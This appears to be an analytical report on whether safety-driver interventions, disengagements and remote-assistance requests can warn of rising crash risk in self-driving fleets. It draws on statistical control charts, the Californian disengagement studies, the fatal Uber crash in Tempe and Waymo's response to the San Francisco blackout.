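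The right threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If an alarm only makes an engineer look at a few recordings, a false alarm every month or two is acceptable. If it takes every car off the road, managers will soon start to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* describes a project that set its threshold based on a tolerable rate of one false alarm every 52 weeks. The project counted weekly reports from field vets, which, like interventions, depend on people's willingness to act as well as on the underlying danger.

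Clustering makes false alarms much more frequent. Suppose each incident produces two interventions and the average is still 20 a day. The variance then doubles, similar to Pan and colleagues' result for Waymo. The Shewhart chart would give a false alarm every 37 days instead of once a year. The CUSUM with a threshold of 15 would give one about every 100 days instead of every six years.

The company could avoid this by counting incidents instead of interventions, for instance by treating all interventions at one junction within ten minutes as a single event. It could also widen the limits. Doubling the variance moves the three-sigma limit from 33.4 to 39.0, which reduces false alarms but makes real rises harder to detect. A third option is a CUSUM based on the negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the average. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of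 outbreaks* tested one on cases of Ross River virus disease, a mosquito-borne illness, in Western Australia.

In that study, the chart's performance also depended heavily on how many days of data the baseline covered. The researchers set the chart to give a false alarm on about one day in 200. With a 7-day baseline, its mean sensitivity was 80 per cent and its median delay was 13 days. With 28 days, sensitivity rose to 100 per cent and the delay fell to 6 days. A longer baseline did not always help, since the delay was 12 days with a 56-day baseline, although the false-alarm rate was also slightly lower.

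An error in the baseline can also make false alarms more frequent. If a company estimates its average from five days, it has only about 100 interventions, and the estimate could easily be 10 per cent too low. The company would then set its CUSUM for a baseline of 18 a day when the true average is 20. With the threshold still at 15, false alarms would come about every four months instead of every six years.

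### Why the warning slows as systems improve

Suppose engineers improve the system until the fleet needs only 2 interventions a day instead of 20. The same 50% rise would then be from 2 to 3 a day. Ten days of counts at the new rate contain as much information as one day did before, so the same chart, updated every ten days, would take about 34 days to raise an alarm instead of 3.4. The company could shorten this delay by updating the chart daily and lowering the threshold, but if it still wanted only one false alarm every six years, it would have to wait more than three weeks for an alarm.

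If uncaught failures have also become ten times rarer, the fleet will have about as many of them in 34 days as it used to have in 3.4, so the longer delay need not do more harm. The delay matters more if the system has improved but drivers have become less attentive, because uncaught failures will then have fallen less than interventions.

The slowdown also applies only to a proportional rise. A new hazard that adds ten interventions a day is easier to detect when the baseline is lower. With a baseline of 20, the hazard raises the average to 30, and the Shewhart chart takes almost four days to detect it. If the baseline is 2, the average rises to 12, far above the new three-sigma limit of 6.2, and the alarm would almost certainly sound on the first day.

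For proportional rises, companies have three main ways to get more information out of each day.

Small fleets can pool their data. Ten similar fleets with 2 interventions a day each have 20 between them, so a problem that doubles interventions in all ten can be detected as quickly as in a single fleet with 20 a day. But if interventions double in only one of the ten, the pooled count rises by 10 per cent. A few companies can also account for most of the total. *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance* (Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban, 2025) compiled more than 39,000 Californian disengagements from 2018 to 2022, and about 61 per cent came from Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz. If one of these companies had tested less, the state's total would have fallen sharply even if every car had performed the same. Pooling is therefore most useful for cars that share software and differ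 mainly in location.

A company can also count smaller events, such as hard braking or near misses, that happen more often than interventions. If hard braking is ten times as common, the company can regain the lost speed of detection without anyone else's data. But the smaller the event, the weaker its link to harm may be. A company could quickly and precisely measure a rise in braking that has no effect on safety.

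The last option is to watch one narrow category of request, as Waymo did with an alert on requests about traffic lights that had lost power. Suppose a fleet's cars send 500 requests for help a day, of which 2 concern dark traffic lights. If a power cut raises those 2 to 12, the total rises to 510, which is well within ordinary variation, but the count for dark lights is six times its usual level. This method is the fastest for hazards the company has anticipated, but it misses any outside the chosen categories. A company could combine a few narrow alarms for known hazards with a slower alarm on the total.

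### Following a fleet whose rate is changing

The charts so far assume a constant baseline, but a test fleet's intervention rate should fall as engineers correct faults. Recurrent-event models allow the underlying rate to change. Engineers use them for events that can happen repeatedly to the same machine, such as breakdowns or software errors.

Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, applied such models to the same two years of Californian disengagements that Pan and colleagues later analysed. For each car i on day t, their model is:

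expected disengagements = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the fleet's disengagement rate per 1,000 miles on that date. Companies reported mileage only by month, so the researchers spread each month's miles evenly over its days. They tried three standard formulas for how λ₀ changes over time, and a flexible curve that can follow less regular patterns. The table gives each fleet's average rate and its change under the best standard formula. The last column shows the monthly trend that Pan and colleagues found with their simpler method.

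| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Miles | Average per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end | Monthly trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.083 | About 0.1 to 0.05 | −2% |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.120 | 0.2 to 0.05 | −7% |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | 10 to 0.1 | −14% |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | Constant at 0.6 | +1% |

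Hong and colleagues concluded that reliability was improving overall. Pan and colleagues were more cautious about Waymo. Their Poisson model gave weak evidence that Waymo's rate was declining, but once they allowed for clustering, the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 5 per cent a month to a rise of 1 per cent. They recommended monitoring the rate for longer before reporting progress. That seems right, since a company should have to allow for clustering when it tries to prove improvement, just as it does when it sets an alarm.

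Pony AI's fall from 10 to 0.1 is also less impressive than it looks, because the high starting rate depends on two cars that drove very little and had all of the company's disengagements in the first 200 days. Neither analysis could correct for the kind of road. Hong and colleagues point out that the data did not include the test environment, such as busy streets or motorways, so a move to easier roads could explain part of any decline.

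They also tested whether some cars had persistently higher rates than others in the same fleet, and found almost no sign of it. The clustering in Waymo's monthly counts may therefore come more from causes the whole fleet shared, such as software, routes or weather, than from a few bad cars. This supports using one chart for a fleet. But Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each, so the test could have missed moderate differences between cars.

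Engineers mostly use these models to measure progress or, as in *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), to plan tests. To get a warning from one, a company would compare new counts with the fitted curve. This could reveal a problem that a fixed baseline would hide. If a fleet's interventions have been falling by 7 per cent a month, 20 a day should drop to about 13 after six months. If drivers still intervene 20 times a day, the count is about 55 per cent above the curve, although it has not risen. The company has to make this comparison before refitting the curve to the new data, because refitting would bend it towards the new counts and hide the difference.

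### How a software release resets the baseline

A smooth curve poorly describes a fleet that gets a major software update every few weeks. Pan and colleagues treat each software change as a repair, after which engineers have to compare the new failure rate with the old one. The old baseline may no longer apply, and the company needs time to estimate a new one. At 20 interventions a day, it takes 20 days to collect the 400 needed to estimate the average with a standard error of about 5 per cent, which is too long for a company that releases software every fortnight.

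A company can find out sooner whether a new software release raises the intervention rate by installing it in half of its cars and sending both halves onto the same roads on the same days. Suppose drivers of the old version intervene 10 times a day in total and drivers of the new one 15 times. After four days, the totals would be about 40 and 60. If the two versions were equally good, the new one would account for 60 or more of the 100 interventions only about 3 times in 100. Weather and traffic affect both halves equally, so they are unlikely to explain the difference. Drivers might still intervene more because unfamiliar software makes them nervous, which is a reason to replay some of the interventions before blaming the release.

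A company that resets its baseline after every release can miss a gradual rise in interventions. If each release raises the rate by 5 per cent, no single step is likely to raise an alarm, but after ten releases the rate is 63 per cent higher. A moving baseline has the same weakness. *FluBreaks*, which uses internet searches to detect influenza epidemics, takes its baseline from the previous seven weeks and leaves a gap of one week before the current count. The gap delays an epidemic's effect on the baseline, but a rise that continued for months would still become part of it. A company should therefore also compare every release with a fixed baseline, such as the rate on a standard set of roads a year ago.

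### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm shows only that the count is higher than chance would easily explain. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) complain that most monitoring of machine-learning systems stops at the alarm. In their method, the operator responds to an alarm by checking the true outcomes of a small random sample of recent cases and calculating an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a set limit, the system keeps running with minor corrections. If it is above the limit, people take over the system's decisions while the operator returns to an earlier version or retrains the model. A waiting period prevents the operator from making such large changes too often.

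The tests of the method used image-recognition datasets and artificial data, so they do not show how well it would work for cars. But a fleet's engineers could also check a random sample. After an alarm, they could replay 50 interventions chosen at random from the past week. Using the shares from the earlier model, about 28 of the 50 would be necessary if hazards had doubled, and about 14 if drivers had become nervous. That difference is usually large enough to tell the two explanations apart.

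The company should decide on its response before the alarm sounds, because managers under commercial pressure can always find a reason to wait for another day of data. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, propose that each signal should have a trigger, an action and a person with the authority to take it, and that the response should become stronger if the problem persists. Theirs is a design proposal without a field test. For the fleet in the example, such rules might look like this:

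| Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM passes 10 | Check the mileage and logs, and compare roads, releases and drivers | Engineer on duty, the same day |
| CUSUM passes 15 | Stop installing the newest release and replay 50 random interventions | Safety engineer, within a day |
| Replays show more necessary interventions than usual | Close the affected roads to automated driving or return to the earlier release | Safety manager, immediately |
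| One intervention that probably prevented a serious injury | Suspend automated driving in those conditions | Engineer on duty, immediately |

With the counts of 27, 31, 29 and 33, the engineer on duty would start checking on day three and the safety engineer would stop the release on day four. The last rule does not depend on the count, because a single very serious failure can justify action and a company that waited for the CUSUM would lose days.

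Dai and colleagues add that thresholds should balance missed detections, false alarms, delay and human reviewers' workload. If replaying 50 interventions after each alarm takes a team two days, an alarm every three days would leave it little time for other work.

The company's response to an alarm will change the data it collects afterwards. If it closes a difficult road, interventions will fall because the cars no longer drive there, even if the problem remains. If it warns drivers to be careful, they may intervene more often as a precaution, and the further rise in the count will seem to confirm the alarm. The company should record the date of every alarm and response, recalculate the expected count for the driving that remains, and restart the CUSUM from zero. It can test a repair by sending a few cars back to the closed road with experienced drivers and comparing their intervention rate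 with the rate before the alarm.

A remedy that does nothing may still appear to work. The company acts after days with unusually many interventions, and if those days were partly bad luck, the next few will probably have fewer anyway. To check for this, the company can apply the remedy to only half of its cars. If interventions fall equally in both halves, the remedy probably made no difference. For a serious hazard, though, the company should protect the whole fleet at once, even though it will learn less about whether the remedy works.

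A successful response also makes the alarm harder to evaluate. If the company closes a dangerous road in time, no crash follows, and the records look the same as they would after a false alarm. Someone who later compared alarms with crashes might therefore conclude that the alarms were useless. The replays help prevent this mistake because they show how many of the interventions before the alarm were necessary.

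## Whether disengagements track crashes in road testing

An alarm on the intervention rate is useful only if interventions are related to crashes. California is the best place to check, because for about a decade companies testing self-driving cars there had to report both. Researchers have analysed these reports since 2016, but none of the main studies tests whether a rise in a company's disengagements preceded a rise in its crashes.

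### What the Californian studies compared

Dixit, Chand and Nair published an early analysis in 2016, when the state had little more than a year of data. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) added a second year. Boggs and colleagues (2020) examined who had started each disengagement and why. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a report for the US Department of Transportation, summarises that study's results. *A Crash Injury Model Involving Autonomous Vehicle* (Sinha, Vu and colleagues, 2021) deals mainly with the crashes.

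| Study | Period | Data | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dixit and colleagues | Sept 2014 to Nov 2015 | 460,097 miles, 10 accidents | Accidents against miles, by month |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Sept 2014 to Nov 2016 | 1,116,605 miles, 5,328 disengagements, 42 accidents | Companies against each other |
| Boggs and colleagues | Sept 2014 to Nov 2018 | 3,669,472 miles, 159,840 disengagements, 124 crashes | Disengagements started by the driver against those started by the system |
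| Sinha and colleagues | Oct 2014 to June 2020 | 259 crashes, plus Google's disengagements to 2019 | Crashes with injuries against crashes without |

Dixit and colleagues found a strong link between accidents and miles driven, rather than between accidents and disengagements. A correlation of 1 means that two counts move in perfect step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation between a company's monthly accidents and its monthly miles was 0.73. For Google alone it was 0.49, and chance would produce a result that strong about once in 15 tries. The correlation between running totals of accidents and miles was 0.98, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Running totals can only go up, so total accidents would also correlate closely with the number of days since testing began.

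The study also compared disengagements initiated by the system with those initiated by the driver. In months when the system gave up control more often per mile, drivers also took over more often on their own initiative, again with a correlation of 0.73. This is some evidence that drivers respond to the system's faults. But only Google and Mercedes-Benz reported both kinds, and Google averaged about 1.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles while Mercedes-Benz averaged about 980. Pooling two companies with such different rates can produce a high correlation even if the two kinds of disengagement are uncorrelated within each company.

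Banerjee and colleagues calculated an average of 127 disengagements per accident. The figure was 18 at Waymo, 20 at Cruise (the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors), 135 at Nissan and 572 at Delphi. Nissan and Delphi had one accident each, so their figures depend heavily on luck. Waymo's low figure probably reflects which disengagements it chose to report. In *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, Anand quotes Waymo's report for 2016, in which the company listed 124 disengagements but said its cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons.

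The average number of disengagements per crash is also unstable. Boggs and colleagues' larger sample had 1,289 disengagements for every crash, but the figure drops to about 104 without the disengagements from two companies, which accounted for about 147,000 of them. Because two companies can change the ratio twelvefold, it cannot be used to convert disengagements into expected crashes.

Banerjee and colleagues' accident rates cannot be used to test the link either, because they calculated most of them from the disengagement rates:

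accidents per mile = disengagements per mile / disengagements per accident

The study used the median car in each fleet for disengagements per mile. This puts Cruise's accident rate at 8.8 per 1,000 miles, whereas dividing its 14 accidents by its roughly 10,000 miles gives 1.4. Even the lower rate looks too high, since Cruise had one crash every 6,270 miles the following year, or about 0.16 per 1,000 miles. Some of the 14 accidents may have happened after the mileage records end.

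Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, in *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, addressed the question more directly by modelling disengagements and crashes together. They sorted events into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without one, and crashes without a disengagement. Their nested logit model estimates how circumstances change the chance of each outcome and allows for some outcomes being more alike than others. They also fitted switching-regime models, which can account for disengagements not being random, since a driver who takes over has often seen a problem developing.

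Software failures and the behaviour of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. Khattak and colleagues concluded that disengagements are part of how these cars stay safe, which is plausible, but their three outcomes do not include ordinary driving with neither a disengagement nor a crash. Their model also classifies events that have already happened, so it does not test whether disengagements warn of later crashes. That would require comparing the driving that follows many disengagements with the driving that follows few.

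Boggs and colleagues analysed 5,731 disengagements, after removing planned tests, unclear cases and the two companies with very high counts, and found that drivers had started 75 per cent of them. Their study did not aim to predict crashes. Boggs (2019) had earlier treated disengagements as near-miss crashes in the dissertation *Harnessing Crash and Disengagement Data to Analyze the Safety Performances*, on the grounds that the driver makes a crash less likely by taking control. That is reasonable for some disengagements, but it assumes a link between disengagements and crashes that researchers would need to prove before using disengagements as an early warning.

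The drivers' share has since grown. Khan and colleagues found that people started an average of 86 per cent of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, sometimes as a precaution. Only 4 per cent of the reports contained a distinct description of the event. The rest repeated wording used elsewhere, so it would be hard to identify the disengagements that nearly ended in a crash. Khan and colleagues classified the causes of disengagements and left the study of crashes to later papers.

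Sinha and colleagues give a good reason to distrust even a falling count. As Google's cars covered more miles, the system gave up control less and less often, but drivers took over at a steady or slightly rising rate. The system may have improved, or drivers may have learned where it fails and taken over before it could, which would lower the count of system failures without any improvement. The reports lack the detail to distinguish between these explanations.

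### Why association is weak evidence of a warning

Two companies can differ in both disengagements and crashes simply because one drives more. Suppose two fleets have identical cars, but one drives 10,000 miles a month and the other 100,000. The larger fleet will have about ten times as many of both. Disengagements and crashes will be strongly correlated, but a month with many disengagements won't help predict the next month's crashes.

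Dividing by miles removes only part of this problem. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), which introduces two studies of crash risk by time and place, contrasts a Tuesday morning highway commute with driving past downtown bars at 2 a.m. on a weekend. A fleet that drives late at night in a city centre will probably have more disengagements and more crashes per mile than one that drives on highways during the morning commute. Both rates reflect when and where the cars drive, which the company already knows.

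Safety drivers can also do little about many of the crashes. Sinha and colleagues found that the other party was at fault in 88 per cent of the 259 crashes, and that 62 per cent were rear-end collisions. The test car was in manual mode in 46 per cent. A count of failures in automated driving should not be expected to predict crashes in manual mode, and including them makes any real link harder to see.

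A self-driving car's unusual behaviour can contribute to a crash even when another driver is legally to blame, as in a case that Banerjee and colleagues describe. A Waymo car stopped before a right turn and then edged forward to see the traffic. The driver behind assumed it was going, moved off and hit it. A company should want to know about such behaviour, but the intervention rate is a poor way to find it, because the safety driver may see nothing wrong until the impact.

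In another of their cases, the takeover was part of the accident. A pedestrian began to cross, and the Waymo car's software planned to yield, but the car did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and could do little except brake, and a car changing lanes behind hit the Waymo from the rear. Such cases link disengagements to crashes in the data but give no advance warning.

The number of crashes is also very small. The table covers Waymo, which began as Google's project, over three reporting years. The first two rows come from Banerjee and colleagues, and the third comes from Bigelow's (2018) *Car and Driver* article, *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports*. The rates come from simple division.

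| Reporting year | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Crashes | Per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Nov 2015 | 424,332 | 341 | 0.80 | 9 | 2.1 |
| To Nov 2016 | 635,868 | 123 | 0.19 | 16 | 2.5 |
| To Nov 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 0.18 | 4 | 1.1 |

In the second year, disengagements per mile fell by three-quarters while crashes per mile rose slightly. In the third, disengagements barely changed and the crash rate more than halved. The crash counts are too low to show that the two rates are unrelated. If the true crash rate had stayed the same throughout, chance would produce differences this large about a third of the time. Some of the 16 crashes may also belong to a later period, as with Cruise.

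A proper test would check whether crashes became more common after months with an unusually high disengagement rate. The yearly reports list miles and disengagements by month, so a researcher could run this test on past data. Yearly totals are not enough, because a crash in February could appear linked to a run of disengagements in October, even though the disengagements came eight months after the crash.

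Even with monthly figures, one company's record would probably be too short to show a link. Suppose half of Waymo's miles in these 39 months followed months with a high disengagement rate, and crashes were twice as common in that half. The 29 crashes would split about 19 to 10. If there were no link, the miles after high-rate months would still have at least 19 crashes about 7 per cent of the time, so the doubling would be hard to distinguish from luck. A researcher would need about 70 crashes to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

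### Cruise in 2017

Cruise's record for the year to November 2017 shows how far disengagements and crashes can diverge. According to Bigelow, the company drove 131,676 miles, or 26 per cent of the state's total, but its cars were in 21 of the 27 reported crashes. In September and October, Cruise reported more crashes than disengagements each month.

Someone watching only the disengagements would have been pleased with Cruise's progress.

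| Period | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 11,839 | 30 | 395 |
| Last three months | 62,689 | 12 | 5,224 |

Cruise's disengagement rate improved thirteenfold. At the year's average of one crash every 6,270 miles, Cruise would have had about two crashes in the first three months and ten in the last three. Crashes could therefore have overtaken disengagements in the autumn without the cars becoming more dangerous per mile, because Cruise was driving much more and had far fewer disengagements. But the falling disengagement rate did not show that crashes had become rarer.

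Cruise had about 4.5 times as many disengagements per mile as Waymo and 14 times as many crashes per mile. Cruise attributed its crashes at least partly to testing almost entirely in San Francisco, where it drove more than 125,000 of its miles. Busy streets could account for much of the difference in both rates. The same records can support an association between disengagements and crashes across companies, even though Cruise still had several crashes a month after its own disengagements fell sharply.

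### Uber before the Tempe crash

Uber's internal figures for 2017 cover many more interventions. *Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reports them from documents obtained by the news site Recode. In the week ending 8 March 2017, drivers took over about once every 0.8 miles, slightly more often than at the end of January, when they took over once every 0.9 miles. Takeovers needed to prevent a serious accident happened about once every 200 miles, and that rate had improved significantly.

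The total and the serious cases were therefore moving in opposite directions. In a week of just over 20,000 miles, Uber's drivers would have taken over about 25,000 times, and only about 100 of those would have prevented a serious accident. Serious takeovers could have doubled without visibly changing the total. The fleet's weekly mileage had also quadrupled since early February, so new routes or drivers might have caused the slight worsening.

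Anand, writing for BuzzFeed News, obtained separate figures for Arizona from the same week. On Scottsdale Road, a wide, straight street, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions. On a loop at Arizona State University they averaged 1.3 miles, 15 per cent better than the week before, and drove 449 miles without a critical intervention. Uber told Anand that its counts could include cars returning control to the driver near the end of a trip. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who advised the government on automation, thought the drivers were regularly intervening out of caution, and warned against judging the programme on one week.

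In early 2018, Uber was reportedly missing a target of 13 miles per intervention. It could still have improved greatly since 2017, if it was counting interventions the same way as before. The target shows that managers were following the rate.

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, an operations manager in Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the company's executives to warn that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage" (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). He wrote that in February a car had been damaged nearly every other day, usually because of the operator's behaviour or the technology, and that several backup drivers did not seem to have been properly vetted or trained.

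Five days later, one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 19 min 25 s | Warns that it is disengaging | Takes control 3 seconds later, then soon switches it back on |
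| 6 s | Drives at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

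The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she glanced there 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

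The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also found serious faults at Uber. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the emergency braking alone would have avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and reduced the impact to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Uber had also removed the second operator from its cars, and it rarely checked the video of the remaining operator. The NTSB traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk.

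### Whether Uber's rate warned of the crash

The rate did show that the system was immature. A car that needs a person to intervene every mile or so is dangerous as soon as that person stops watching, and Uber could reasonably have concluded from the rate in 2017 that each car needed two operators, or one who was closely monitored. But the same reasoning applied on every route, every day for a year, so Uber could not have learned from the rate that March 2018 was more dangerous than the months before.

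It was also badly suited to revealing this danger, because the crash happened when the driver failed to intervene. As in the earlier examples, inattention would barely have changed the count. If the share of serious failures that drivers caught had dropped from 99 to 90 per cent, the distance between serious takeovers would have risen from 200 to 220 miles, an apparent improvement, even though drivers would have missed ten times as many serious failures.

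The operator's record showed no obvious sign of trouble either. She had responded to the last disengagement within three seconds and logged it as instructed. The car then drove itself for 19 minutes, or about 8 miles at an average of 25 miles an hour. If Uber had been meeting its target of 13 miles per intervention, more than half of all 8-mile stretches would have had no intervention. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

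Counting takeovers for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk might have revealed the fault in the software. The system's design did not account for such pedestrians, and Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Attentive operators may have taken over for them before. If so, a few of those takeovers would have been much more informative than thousands for rough braking. The NTSB also found that Uber expected operators in an emergency to step in only if a collision was imminent, and not just because the system had misclassified something. Such an instruction discourages the interventions that would expose the fault early.

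Video from the camera facing the operators was the best evidence about them. Uber said managers made random checks, but it could not document how often. Reviewing a few hours of this footage each week would have measured attention directly. After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring of operators and put a second person in the car.

Miller's email came closest to a timely warning. It was based on minor damage and knowledge of the staff, and the passages Corbett quotes don't mention the takeover rate. Five days was enough time for Uber to suspend testing, as it did in Tempe and Pittsburgh after the crash. However, this case can't show how reliable such warnings usually are, because similar emails are forgotten when no disaster follows.

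The damage figures are also hard to reconcile with Uber's official record, which listed 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, or about two a month. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have been counting damage from manual driving or bumps too small for the record. The record contained nothing resembling the fatal crash, so an analyst who used only that source would have had little reason to expect such a crash.

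### What validating an early indicator takes

Researchers can gather much more evidence for another candidate indicator, hard braking, as Google's research shows. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, used data from cars connected to Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. They counted each time a car slowed more sharply than a set threshold and divided the total by the distance driven. They then compared the braking rate on each stretch of road with ten years of police-reported crashes there.

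Their sample covered about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia, with 1.7 million crashes between them. That is several thousand times the number of crashes in any of the disengagement studies. The model for each segment was:

expected crashes = traffic volume × length × years × crash rate

Li and colleagues used a negative binomial model, which allows for clustering, and let the crash rate vary with hard braking, road type, number of lanes and whether there was a ramp. The model therefore compared segments with similar features and adjusted for traffic, which removes much of the shared exposure that weakens the disengagement studies.

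Roads with more hard braking had more crashes in both states. Both results were statistically significant, but with so much data, even a very weak link can be. The link was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient for the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If these are natural logarithms, doubling the braking rate goes with 17 per cent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 per cent more in California.

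Li and colleagues illustrate the link with a stretch of Californian freeway where two ramps lie about 100 metres apart and fast traffic has to cross between them. It had more than 80 crashes in ten years and over 70 times the average braking rate for the state's freeways. However, they chose this example because of its crashes. Under the Californian coefficient, a 70-fold difference in braking would correspond to only about 9 per cent more crashes, with the other features held equal.

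Timing is a bigger problem for using hard braking as an early warning. The braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from previous years, so the braking was mostly measured after the crashes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their result to stable features, such as road layout and local driving habits. In Google's summary, *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk*, Arora and Li (2026) suggest using these events as leading measures. The study supports using them to find dangerous places, but it does not show that a rise in braking on a road precedes a rise in crashes there.

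Li and colleagues cite two conditions for using another event as a substitute for crashes: it should have a similar cause, and its frequency should correlate strongly with that of crashes. Hard braking meets the first condition fairly well, because drivers who brake hard to avoid a collision sometimes brake too late. Interventions meet it only partly, because they include both takeovers for a pedestrian the car failed to detect, which share a cause with crashes, and takeovers at the end of a trip, which do not. Researchers should therefore test the correlation with crashes separately for necessary interventions and for all interventions.

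To serve as a warning, the intervention rate must also rise before crashes do. To test this, a company could fix its definition of an intervention and its alarm threshold in advance, record every alarm, and compare the weeks after each alarm with similar weeks that had no alarm. Most fleets would have too few crashes for this comparison, so the company would have to start with near misses that the car records whether or not the driver intervenes. It would also have to account for any crashes or near misses it prevented by responding to an alarm.

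California now collects data on hard braking by automated cars, but whether that braking tracks crashes would need a separate test. Google's data came from ordinary navigation sessions, in which people do most of the braking. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system delayed braking for a second and then planned only a gradual slowdown, so a count of the system's hard braking would have recorded nothing before the impact.

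## What remote assistance requests showed in the San Francisco blackout

A driverless taxi has no safety driver, so the nearest equivalent to a disengagement is a request for remote assistance. The main companies refuse to publish how often their cars make these requests. But after a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights, a state regulator asked the company what had happened. Waymo's answer gives the approximate time when requests surged, which outsiders can compare with the disruption on the streets.

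### The afternoon of the power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric's (PG&E) customers in San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it may go, and waits for an answer.

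Waymo (2026) described the day in its 30 January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. The table adds outage times from CBT News' *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in San Francisco after blackout disruptions* and the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | Some traffic lights are already dark, but the cars have no notable trouble | Waymo |
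| 1:09 pm | The main outage begins | CBT News |
| About 3 pm | The outage peaks | CBT News |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| 4 pm | Waymo tells a newspaper that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation begin to exceed the usual volume markedly, and answers slow down | Waymo |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts that a Waymo car is blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire | Mass Transit |
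| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service | Waymo |

Requests surged about two hours after the outage peaked. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars handled the outage at first, but its scale became a problem as it lasted into the evening. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the cars encountered more and more unlit traffic signals and sent more requests than the remote staff could handle. It also got dark at about 5 pm, which might have made unlit signals harder to recognise, although Waymo did not give this as a cause.

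Waymo blames the slow answers on the number of requests, but there may have been other causes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and a car with a bad connection can wait a long time even if an assistant is free. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected advice or that Waymo might have managed its request queue badly. Outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed without the number of requests per minute and the response times.

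### What the company and the city counted

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times, or nearly twice per car on average. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) appears to have confused stops with cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled.

Waymo pointed out that not all of these long stops happened at dark signals. It had said in an earlier blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would not have involved a long stop.

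The two sides agree on how many cars people had to retrieve. In over 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops, the car drove on by itself, which leaves at most 63 retrievals, and the city counted at least 63.

Waymo and SFCTA describe the effect on emergency services very differently. Waymo said it could not speak for the emergency crews and knew of two cars that crews had moved. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. These incidents involved at least three cars, a tiny share of the stops. The number of stops is a poor measure of harm because a car that stands for three minutes on an empty side street counts as much as one that blocks an ambulance.

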